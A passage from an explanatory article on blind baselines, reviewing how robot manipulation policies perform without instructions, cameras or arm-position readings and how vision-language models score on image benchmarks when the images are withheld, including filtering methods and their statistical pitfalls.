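- In Object, the arm picks up a grocery item, such as a bottle of salad dressing, and puts it in a basket. Each task has its own arrangement of other items, so the arrangement identifies the task.
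- In Spatial, all ten tasks have the same goal, and only the objects' starting positions differ.
- Long has longer tasks, but each scene again belongs to a single task.

The test tasks also repeat the training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instruction, objects, background and success condition stay the same, and only the starting positions shift slightly. A policy that recognises the scene can therefore repeat what the demonstrator did there.

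Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a is the action and v is the image. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, and I(ℓ; a | v) is how much that uncertainty falls when the action is also known. If every scene has only one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, so I(ℓ; a | v) must be zero too. A policy then cannot learn from the demonstrations to depend on the instruction.

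If ten instructions are equally common in one scene, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A policy that can't read the instruction can choose the right task at most 10% of the time, which it can achieve by always attempting the same one. That limit gives Goal a reference point that the other suites lack.

### Training a policy without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA model with and without instructions and tested both versions on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark. The retrained blind agent, which received only images, succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the full agent. Scenes and tasks were very similar in training and testing, so the blind agent could usually infer the task from the images alone. But the full agent failed more than half the time, and a more capable one might gain more from its instructions.

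On LIBERO, the retrained blind agent scored 99.6% on Object, slightly more than the full agent's 98.8%. It scored 90.2% on Spatial and 86.0% on Long, compared with the full agent's 97.8% and 92.0%. On Goal, the blind agent scored 9.8% and the full agent 97.4%. A policy that always did the same task would score about 10% on Goal.

A third experiment trained policies on more varied data, recorded on real robots, and tested them in a simulator called SimplerEnv. During training, the policy without instructions reproduced the demonstrators' actions fairly well, with an error of 0.13 against 0.08 for the full agent. In the simulator, its success rate was close to zero, while a policy with the same design that did receive instructions scored 55.2%. Lian and colleagues conclude that the policy without instructions had learned visual shortcuts that failed in unfamiliar surroundings. But both policies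 faced the same unfamiliar images, so the instructions must have supplied information that the images did not, most likely which task to do.

In *TurboVLA*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect for a small VLA model. Its average score over the four LIBERO suites fell from 97.6% to 68.5% without language. They don't say whether they retrained the model without language. They probably did, because they list the result beside a version that must have been trained separately, but the 29-point gap could also come from taking language away from a model already trained with it.

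The average makes the loss look more evenly spread across the suites than it was. Without instructions, the model still scored 99.8% on Object, and its largest drop was on Goal. If its Goal score fell from 98.2% to about 10%, that suite alone would account for 22 points of the 29-point drop in the average. The LangForce policy had a similar average without instructions, 71.4%, for the same reason.

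### Taking the instructions away from a trained policy

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, such as a different camera angle or different lighting. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest effect of the seven. This could mean that the policies understood language well enough to cope with new wording, or that they barely used it.

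The researchers tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger policies, a blank instruction. Its score on Object hardly changed. They report a significant drop only on Long, which they attribute to longer tasks needing more guidance.

That account implies that OpenVLA-OFT also did well on Goal without instructions, which is hard to believe because all ten Goal tasks share one scene. Xie and Alanwar cite the same experiment as showing a large drop in performance on Goal. In their own tests, OpenVLA-OFT completed the intended Goal task in only 10–13% of attempts when given nonsense or empty instructions. It usually turned on the stove or put the bowl on the stove, and succeeded when that happened to be the task.

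Other policies react differently. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced each instruction with an unrelated sentence. They tested two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of some of their disabled agents with that of the retrained one. "Unreadable" means nonsense or nothing.

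| Policy | Change | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' policy | Retrained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | Unreadable instruction at test time | 82–86 | 100 | 10 | not tested |
| π0.5 | Unrelated sentence at test time | 66.4 | 64.9 | 11.7 | 78.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Unrelated sentence at test time | 53.2 | 52.8 | 4.0 | 59.6 |
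| FastWAM | Unrelated sentence at test time | 37.4 | 87.0 | 4.8 | 47.6 |

With the right instructions, the retrained policy's counterpart and the three models in the lower rows all scored at least 92% on every suite.

Every policy falls to around 10% or below on Goal. On Object, the results range from 52.8% to 100%, even though the retrained policy shows that the suite doesn't require instructions. GR00T N1.7 therefore has a disabled gap of 46 points for an input it could have learned to do without. An unrelated sentence may disrupt it, much as a black image can disrupt a policy that has never seen one. The policies are different networks with different training, so the table can't show how much any one of them would recover through retraining.

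Zhou and colleagues give individual examples of the OpenVLA-OFT pattern. When they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements. They give no success rates for these examples, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

### Swapping one instruction for another

Blanking the instruction shows whether a policy still succeeds without it, but not whether the policy would have followed a different instruction. A cue-swap test, which changes an input to another valid value, can show this directly. The scene stays the same, but the instruction names another task that is possible there. The policy may then do the new task, the old one or neither. Both instructions come from the benchmark, so the test also avoids giving the policy an unfamiliar kind of text.

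Fei and colleagues changed the instruction "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both, and made similar swaps in other tasks. Success at the new tasks fell almost to zero. In recordings of the attempts, the policies still tended to pursue the original object.

Xie and Alanwar used the same method on a larger scale, with 21,350 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT. After each attempt, they checked the success condition of every task in the suite to see which one the policy had completed. On Goal, it did the newly requested task in 97% of attempts. On Object, it did so in 0–1% and completed the scene's usual task in 97–100%. A single network trained on all the suites did the newly requested task in 98% of attempts on Goal and 0% on Object.

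They also degraded the Goal instructions in stages. When the instructions were paraphrased, OpenVLA-OFT still performed the requested task in 97% of attempts. The rate fell to 74% when they kept only the content words, to 67% when they dropped words at random, and to the 10–13% already described when they used gibberish. OpenVLA-OFT's actions clearly depended on the text in this suite.

The other policies also mostly stuck to the usual object in Object scenes, but less consistently. Jiang and colleagues also tested real robots in six scenes where several objects were visible and within the arm's reach.

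| Test | Policy | Completed the new request | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, Xie and Alanwar | OpenVLA-OFT | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| Object, Xie and Alanwar | π0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| Object, Jiang and colleagues | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Object, Jiang and colleagues | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Object, Jiang and colleagues | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Object, Jiang and colleagues | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
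| Real robots, Jiang and colleagues | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robots, Jiang and colleagues | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The two results for π0.5 on Object differ widely. The teams fine-tuned or obtained their versions of the model separately and may have chosen different swaps, so the figure for one version may not hold for another. In Xie and Alanwar's test, π0.5 completed neither the old task nor the new one in 42% of attempts. The new instruction often disrupted the old behaviour without producing the new one.

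A drop in success when the text changes is poor evidence that a policy follows instructions. Unrelated sentences lowered GR00T N1.7's success on Object by 46 points, so the policy was clearly sensitive to the text. But when the text asked for a different object, the policy delivered that object in only one of 200 attempts.

### An instruction can register without steering the arm

One possible explanation is that the network loses the name of the new object before it chooses a movement. Jiang and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. For each of ten Object scenes, they wrote six instructions, one for the usual object and five for others in view. They averaged the activations over the instruction's words and trained a probe to identify the requested object from that average. The probe was right almost every time,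 both before and after the policies were fine-tuned. The same was true for the real-robot scenes.

So the information is still present in the part of the network that processes the instruction. This is a fairly weak finding by itself, because the probe reads activations from the positions of the text that contains the object's name, and a policy could carry that name through all its layers without ever using it.

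A second analysis examined how the policies calculate movements. These policies refine each action over several rounds, and the researchers converted the network's intermediate activations into provisional actions at every layer and round. They then measured the average squared difference between the provisional actions under the original and changed instructions. Switching to an unrelated sentence generally made the largest difference, followed by naming another object in the scene, and then naming an object that wasn't there. The instruction therefore did affect the calculation of the movement. But the measure captures only the size of a change, so a slightly different path to the usual object can count as much as a movement towards the new one.

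Jiang and colleagues also estimated that 26–28% of the input to π0.5's action-generating part came from the instruction on LIBERO, but only about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Yet unrelated sentences lowered π0.5's success on RoboTwin from 72.8% to 48.9%, so these shares do not measure how important language is to the policy.

Fine-tuning may weaken the link between instructions and actions. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 had similar activations for instructions that named the same object, whatever the scene. Afterwards, its middle layers grouped these instructions mainly by scene. This would be expected if the policy had learned from the demonstrations that the scene determines the task. The researchers do not claim that this change causes the failure to follow instructions. Testing that would require changing these activations and checking whether the arm went to a different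 object.

### Is it fair to say that policies ignore language?

Fei and colleagues write that the models they tested "tend to ignore language instructions completely". This is true of OpenVLA-OFT on Object but not on Goal, where the same network carries out 97–98% of swapped instructions. The better explanation is that a policy learns to use the instruction where its training data makes it necessary.

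The comparison between Goal and Object is imperfect because only in Goal had the policy practised the swapped instruction in the same scene. The Object demonstrations paired each scene with one target, so a swap creates a combination that the policy has never practised. Some of the failures there might therefore reflect difficulty with new combinations. That difficulty can't fully explain the failures of OpenVLA-OFT, which completed the usual task as reliably as it did without the swap, but it may explain many of the attempts in which π0.5 completed neither task.

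Following instructions on Goal also requires less understanding than it seems to. Xie and colleagues trained a version of TurboVLA that received an arbitrary learned code for each task instead of a sentence. It averaged 96.6% on LIBERO, one point less than the version with sentences, and scored 97.2% on Goal. A policy only has to tell the tasks apart to score well on the benchmark. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the objects' names with random nouns, the four policies they tested still completed between 49% and 82% of Goal tasks, presumably by relying on the remaining words.

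If the training data determines which input a policy uses, adding a visual clue to Goal should make the policy rely less on the instruction. To test this, Xie and Alanwar painted a small square in the corner of every image from the main camera, then fine-tuned OpenVLA, the model on which OpenVLA-OFT is based. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour of square, so the image now identified the task in every training example. They also trained a control version without the squares.

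The squares had almost no effect, even though they made the instructions unnecessary. When the instruction and the square disagreed, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of attempts, compared with 93% for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task that the square indicated in only 7–8% of attempts. The researchers attribute this to the original model's existing ability to process instructions. The instructions were enough to fit the demonstrations, so learning to use the squares as well would have done little to improve the fit.

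A small retrained gap doesn't show whether the full agent follows its instructions. If the researchers had also trained a policy with the squares but no instructions, it would probably have learned the colours, because nothing else identified the task, and it might have matched the full agent. The retrained gap for language would then have been close to zero, even though the full agent followed its instructions 92% of the time. So the 44.6% and 47.8% on RoboCasa show that the instructions were mostly unnecessary for those tasks, but only a swap could show whether the full agent was following them.

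Lian and colleagues propose changing the training instead of the data. Their method rewards internal representations that help to predict the instruction better than the image alone does:

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

If every demonstration in a kitchen shows the cabinet being opened, the instruction "open the cabinet" is easy to predict from the image, so knowing the action can improve that prediction very little. The reward is larger where different instructions call for different actions. With this addition, the success rate on SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The gain is consistent with better use of language, but a swap test would give more direct evidence.

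### What the cameras contribute

Robot policies appear to depend on camera images, but some can succeed without the main camera. When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell almost to zero. Some of that loss may have occurred because black frames, like other blank inputs, were unfamiliar to the policies. When they blacked out only the main camera and left the one on the robot's wrist, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts.

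A policy that needs camera images may still not check them for the right object. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from a scene, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. They also moved objects away from their usual positions. The policies OpenVLA and π0 failed every time the shift exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, and the newer π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

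Fei and colleagues found that adding distracting objects barely affected several policies, but moving the target sharply lowered their success. The policies used their images well enough to avoid the distractors, but they seem to have learned where the target usually is more than what it looks like. A policy doesn't need to find an object whose position is fixed. Similarly, the policies didn't need to read the instruction on Object because the task was fixed.

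The same study tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT that has only the main camera, which is in effect a blind baseline for the wrist camera. It scored 95.3% on the standard test, compared with 97.1% for the version with both cameras. When the researchers moved the main camera, the scores fell to 16.8% and 59.7% respectively, so the gap grew from under 2 points to about 43. Judged by the standard test alone, the wrist camera would have seemed to add little.

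### Joint positions and the restart test

The wrist camera was one of several inputs that Chen and colleagues removed in turn from their robot-arm policy, a small VLA model. Their full results on LIBERO, in percent, put vision and language beside an input that gets less attention, the reading of the arm's own position:

| Input removed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
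| Arm position | 33.8 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 2.0 |
| Instruction | 82.0 | 97.2 | 8.8 | 55.2 |
| Image | 82.2 | 96.0 | 85.4 | 31.8 |
| Wrist camera | 92.2 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 53.2 |

Without an instruction, the model lost 88 points on Goal but only 2.4 on Object, the same pattern as in the other studies. Removing the arm's position reduced performance far more than removing the instruction on every suite except Goal.

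The 96.0% score on Object without an image is remarkable if the model had no camera at all. Chen and colleagues explain it by saying that the suite can be solved from the arm's position and the task context, which suggests that they removed both cameras. But they list the wrist camera separately, so they may have removed only the main one. In that case, the result would be much weaker evidence of how well a robot arm can work blind.

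The researchers don't state whether they retrained these agents without the missing input or removed it from agents that were already trained. For the arm's position, they probably retrained the model. On recorded demonstrations, the model without this input predicted the arm's path about as accurately as the full model, with 0.93 to 1.03 times its error. A network that relied on the input would be unlikely to do this if the input were removed after training.

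Although the model predicted the demonstrator's path well, it completed only 18.2% of the Object tasks. Like the navigation agents trained by teacher forcing, it probably made small errors that led to situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

The restart test checked whether those situations were hopeless. Restarted just before the grasp in failed runs, the full model nearly always succeeded and the model without arm position nearly always failed again. The researchers also restarted both models at the grasp itself and from successful runs of the full model, again with 36 attempts per combination:

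| Saved state | Full model succeeds | Model without arm position succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Failed run, before the grasp | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| Failed run, at the grasp | 91.7% | 5.6% |
| Successful run, before the grasp | 100.0% | 38.9% |
| Successful run, at the grasp | 100.0% | 50.0% |

Comparing the 5.6% for the model without arm position with the full model's 100% is biased in the full model's favour, because the test used only states from which the full model had already succeeded and the other model had already failed.

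A fairer comparison tests each model on states that the other one reached. The full model then succeeds in 92–94% of attempts and the model without arm position in 39–50%, so the second model has trouble even when the full model has brought the arm to a good position. Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the position reading helps more by making the right response easier to learn than by adding information, since the cameras largely show where the arm is.

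## Do vision-language models need the image?

General-purpose vision-language models can answer many questions about photographs, scans and videos that they never receive. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images.

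Three of the benchmarks are medical, with questions about X-rays and other scans, microscope images and clinical cases. The other three cover academic subjects and video. Both conditions used the same prompt, which instructed the model to answer from the image and didn't mention that the image might be missing. However, the OpenAI model ran with less reasoning effort without images, because at the higher setting it sometimes never finished. In checks on a few datasets, the lower setting made no significant difference to accuracy.

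When models aren't told that an image is missing, they often write as if they could see it. Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 open questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models described visual details, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. Asked for a car's license plate number, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. Asked which tissue was on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. The team calls such an invented image a mirage. When the team added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described invented images 90–100% of the time. A fluent description of an image is therefore poor evidence that the model used one.

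### A score that includes lucky guesses

The team's main measure, the mirage score, is

accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The mirage score doesn't subtract chance. If a model scores 80% on a yes/no test with images and 50% by guessing without them, its mirage score is 50 / 80 = 62.5%, even though it got no useful information from the text of the questions. Medical benchmarks had the highest mirage scores, which Asadi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing expert questions and to the role of statistics in medicine. Yes/no questions probably contributed too, because one of the three medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists entirely of them.

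For three benchmarks and three models, the team also published the number of questions answered correctly without images. These counts make it possible to subtract chance from both accuracies, which is 20% on the two medical benchmarks here and 25% on MMMU-Pro, the test of academic subjects. All figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
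|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
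| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |

Even after this correction, the models keep between a quarter and two thirds of their performance without the image. That is a large share for tests of visual understanding, though well below 70–80%.

The counts also contradict one of the paper's claims. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy that images added. That would put every mirage score above 50%, but Gemini 3 Pro's was below 50% on both medical benchmarks in the table. On MicroVQA, the model's accuracy was 32.1% without images, and images added 36.7 points.

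Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. It may have made better use of the images, but it may also have noticed more often that they were missing and declined to answer, which would count as wrong. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

To find questions that don't need an image, researchers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three when it was asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which has 30 subjects, it scored higher in 23 subjects when it wasn't told, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

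The prompt's wording therefore changes the gap. Suppose a model scores 60% with images, 44% when they are removed without telling it, and 38% when it is told they are missing and asked to guess. The gap is 16 points with the first baseline and 22 with the second. Telling the model that the images are missing makes the benchmark seem to depend more on them than it does.

The team suggests that the model reasons cautiously from the question's text when told to guess, and that when it behaves as if there were an image, it also picks up on hidden patterns in how the benchmark is written. The team acknowledges that this explanation is an inference.

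A simpler explanation is that the extra instruction, besides announcing the missing image, told the model to rely on its knowledge, take its "best guess" and give a reason for its answer. A model may put less effort into something described as a guess. A prompt that announced the missing image but otherwise asked for the same careful reasoning as before could test this. The comparison also covers only one model, and others may react differently.

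Which version to use depends on the purpose. Researchers who want to know how much of a benchmark is solvable without images should try several wordings and take the highest score, because any blind success shows that the image wasn't needed for that result. The unannounced version doesn't always give the highest score, since a model that detects the missing image may refuse to answer.

Withholding the image without telling the model is the realistic way to test what happens when a patient's upload fails. Asadi and colleagues ran a test of this kind, telling Gemini 3 Pro in the prompt that one image was attached when none was. They asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of medical image. Most answers named a disease, and heart attacks and skin cancer were among the common diagnoses.

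Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's image-free accuracy on both medical benchmarks where the team tested this. The team takes this as a sign that the model had learned the benchmark's patterns, and perhaps some of its questions, from the internet. The prompts in the main experiment included the name, which probably raised the image-free scores there.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

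All these baselines are agents with an ability disabled, but Asadi and colleagues also trained a blind model for one benchmark, ReXVQA, which has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions. On a held-out test set, the model scored higher than every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

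The model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it can't have remembered the test from its original training. It must have learned how the wording of a question and its options relates to the answer. The text-only classifier in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* outscored navigating agents in the same way.

The comparison is unfair to the radiologists and probably to the frontier models. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, and nobody fine-tuned the frontier models on them for this test. The result shows that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered without the X-rays, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can read X-rays. It doesn't show that the frontier models ignored the X-rays, or that X-rays add little. To measure what the X-rays add, the team would have to train a similar model on the same questions with the images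 included. If that model scored 20 points higher than the text-only one, the retrained gap would be large, even though the text-only model had beaten the radiologists.

### Removing questions that blind models can answer

A blind baseline can serve as a filter as well as a comparison. If a model answers a question without the image, researchers can drop that question and retest on the rest. Asadi and colleagues call their version B-Clean:

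1. Run every model in the comparison without images, and record which questions each one answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that at least one model got right.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and also remove whatever it answers correctly.
4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with images.

They applied this to three benchmarks, skipping the third step. It removed 74–77% of the questions. The accuracies with images, in percent, before and after the filter were:

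| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

The three-quarters figure can overstate how many of these questions don't need an image, because the filter also removes questions that a model answers correctly by guessing. If a question has five options and is impossible to answer without the image, the chance that three models guessing independently are all wrong is 0.8³ = 0.512. There is therefore a 49% chance that at least one is right and the filter removes a question that does need the image.

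The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many good questions the filter removed from MicroVQA. If the 240 remaining questions are 51.2% of those that needed the image, there were originally 240 / 0.512, or about 469, which is 45% of the benchmark. The filter removed about 229 of them because of lucky guesses. The same calculation puts the share of questions that needed the image at 50% for MedXpertQA-MM and 59% for MMMU-Pro with four options. These estimates assume that the filter caught every question solvable without the image and that the models guessed independently. If the models tend to make the same guesses, the filter removed fewer good questions.

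### Why scores can fall below chance

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. It answered 37 of the 240 questions correctly, while guessing would average 48. With so few questions, bad luck could explain much of the shortfall, but the filter also makes below-chance scores more likely.

The filtering left only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If GPT-5.1 ignored the images and repeated those answers, it would score zero. A model that partly relies on the text will therefore do badly on the filtered test, while a random guesser will still score 20% because its guesses don't depend on the earlier wrong answers. A model that wasn't used in the filtering also has an advantage, because the questions it could answer without the image weren't deliberately removed. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as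 absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the filtering.

Faulty questions are also more likely to survive. If the official answer is wrong, models that reason sensibly from the text will tend to miss it, so the question stays in. Such questions may be common. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to check the questions that 27 smaller models had all answered incorrectly with images. On its advice, they discarded 24.3% of MMMU-Pro because the questions were ambiguous, had wrong answers, or came with images too blurred to use. Some of the discarded questions may have been sound, because GPT-5.2 may have misjudged difficult ones and the team deliberately discarded doubtful cases.

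### Filters that allow for guessing

Joshi and colleagues filtered 33 datasets by running the same 27 models without images. With so many models, removing every question that any of them got right would be hopeless for multiple choice. The chance that at least one of M random guessers picks the right one of N options is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

If 27 models guess at random on a four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is 99.96%, so removing every question that any model answers correctly would leave almost none. The threshold therefore depends on the type of answer. Where models write a free answer that is hard to guess, one correct answer is enough to remove the question. For most four-option tests, the threshold is six models, just below the 6.75 that would be right on average by guessing.

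A threshold so close to the average number of correct guesses still removes many good questions. If all 27 models guess independently, more than six will be right 53% of the time. Raising the threshold to twelve correct models would cut this to about 2%, but the filter would then miss questions that ten models can answer from the text.

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, average over repeated answers instead. They asked five models each question eight times without the image, and removed the question if more than 50% of the 40 answers were right (80% for yes/no questions). Random guesses would rarely score that high if all 40 were independent, but a model may repeat the same guess. If each model repeats one guess eight times, there are only five independent guesses, and the question is removed if at least three are right, which happens by chance about 10% of the time with four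 options.

For a four-option question that does need the image, the chances of losing it by luck are:

| Filter | Rule for removing a question | Chance of removing a good question |
|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | At least one of 3 models is right | 58% |
| Joshi and colleagues | More than 6 of 27 models are right | 53% |
| Yuan and colleagues | More than half of 40 answers from 5 models are right | Under 0.1% to 10% |

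The averaging filter removed 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, which is a more believable estimate of how many questions current models can usually answer without the image. But if two of the five models always answer a question correctly from memory, its average accuracy is 40%, so it stays in the test and continues to favour those two models.

Thresholds also affect a figure from Joshi and colleagues, who report that models can answer over 70% of VQA-v2 without images. VQA-v2 is the balanced dataset that Goyal and colleagues built from paired photographs. The filter treats it as a free-answer test, so it removes a question if even one of the 27 models answers correctly. But many of the questions have yes/no answers, and the filter removes these whenever one model says "yes" and another says "no". The 70% is the share of questions that at least one model got right, and any individual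 model would score lower.

### Do the rankings change?

Asadi and colleagues report that their filter changed the order of the models on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, the only change was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. On the filtered MMMU-Pro, the two models that swapped were 1.1 points apart, or about five questions out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, they were 0.4 points apart before the filter and 2 points apart after it. The swaps suggest that blind answering had distorted the original rankings, but differences of this size could easily be chance.

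Yuan and colleagues found almost no change in the ranking of 27 models. They also removed questions that were too easy or faulty, which left 7,262. The ranking on this smaller set had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ranking on the full set, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

That isn't strong evidence that blind answering does no harm to rankings, because the models ranged from about 2 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems, and almost any test will put those in roughly the same order. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about rank correlation in general, and show that it quickly becomes high even for random subsets of a benchmark. The filter matters more when comparing two similar models, because a few points gained by guessing from the text can decide which scores higher. However, telling similar models apart also takes more questions, and the filter may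 not leave enough.

### Questions that do need the image

In one recent test, models lost nearly everything when the image disappeared. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images and their original questions from 21 existing benchmarks. They ran six open-weight models with and without the images, and a language model judged the answers. These are the results on the original questions, in percent:

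| Model | With image | Without image | Disabled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 8.7 | 60.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 6.7 | 43.5 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 5.2 | 44.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2 | 7.0 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7 | 5.6 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 5.4 | 34.4 |

The mirage scores here would be 10–15%, while the four frontier models average 70–80%. Both sets of questions come from well-known benchmarks, so the choice of dataset probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

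The answer format is a likely cause. Here the models had to write their own answers, so they had no options to guess from or use as hints. Some of the images come from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. Its multiple-choice version is easy to answer blind, and the five models that Yuan and colleagues used averaged 66.7% on it without the diagrams. When Joshi and colleagues removed the answer options from AI2D, average accuracy with the diagrams fell from 77.6% to 40.5%, so the options evidently help a great deal even when the image is there.

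The six models in this test are also fairly small, and a larger model would know more facts that could stand in for a picture. Singla and colleagues didn't run the commercial models without images because of the cost. They conclude that their questions can't be answered from text, but their evidence supports this only for models of about this size with no training on the questions. A small model also scores zero when it replies that it can't see an image, although it might have guessed correctly if made to answer.

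The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder questions for each image, one of them from the image alone. On these questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.0% with the image and 3.9% without it. Without the image, the model could answer almost none of the questions in either set. The gap is smaller on the harder questions (38.1 points, compared with 60.6 on the original ones) because the model scores lower on them even with the image, not because they depend less on it.

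### Dependence varies by task

A single average for "vision" hides large differences between tasks. Joshi and colleagues calculated the disabled gap separately for different abilities, along with the share of questions that their filter removed:

| Ability | Disabled gap (points) | Questions removed as solvable blind |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 60.2 | 41.6% |
| Locating a described object in the image | 42.3 | 27.7% |
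| Spatial reasoning | 14.9 | 19.0% |
| Mathematics | 13.0 | 47.8% |

Counting has the largest gap, since it is hard to say how many objects are in a picture without seeing it. The filter still removed over 40% of the counting questions. Small numbers are common answers, so guessing "two" often works, and some of the 27 models will guess it. Many mathematics questions can be answered from the text alone, such as one that asks how many times the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30.

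The gap for spatial reasoning is almost as small as for mathematics, probably because the models were bad at spatial tasks even with the images, which left little room for a gap. GLM-4.1V-9B, which led on the filtered spatial test, scored only 25.9% on the original one. The team attributes both small gaps to models relying heavily on patterns in the text, but that explanation fits spatial reasoning less well because the filter found few spatial questions that models could answer blind.

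### Can training make a model look?

Singla and colleagues also tried to reduce their models' reliance on text. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate version of Qwen3.5-4B for each type of rewritten question, changing only the layers that process language. They rewarded correct answers and, to a lesser extent, the right answer format. Accuracy with images rose by 17–27 points on test questions of the same type. On 200 questions from other sources, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%.

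The team interprets this as a partial fix for guessing from text. Higher accuracy with images is consistent with that, but a model could also improve by reasoning better or learning the expected format. It could also make better use of cues in the text, as the models in *SeePhys Pro* did. Testing Qwen3.5-4B without images before and after training would help separate these explanations. If its score without images rose as much as its score with them, the training would have improved its answers without making them depend more on the images.

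## What changes when agents cannot recognise one another?

An agent in a group can see everything around it and still be unable to tell the other agents apart. It then can't remember which of them cooperated, choose a reliable partner, or prepare for a particular opponent's strategy. A blind baseline for recognition hides the agents' identities, as the grey clothing did in the invented trading game. The result depends on whether one agent or the whole group loses the ability to recognise others, because agents respond to one another.

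### What recognition is worth

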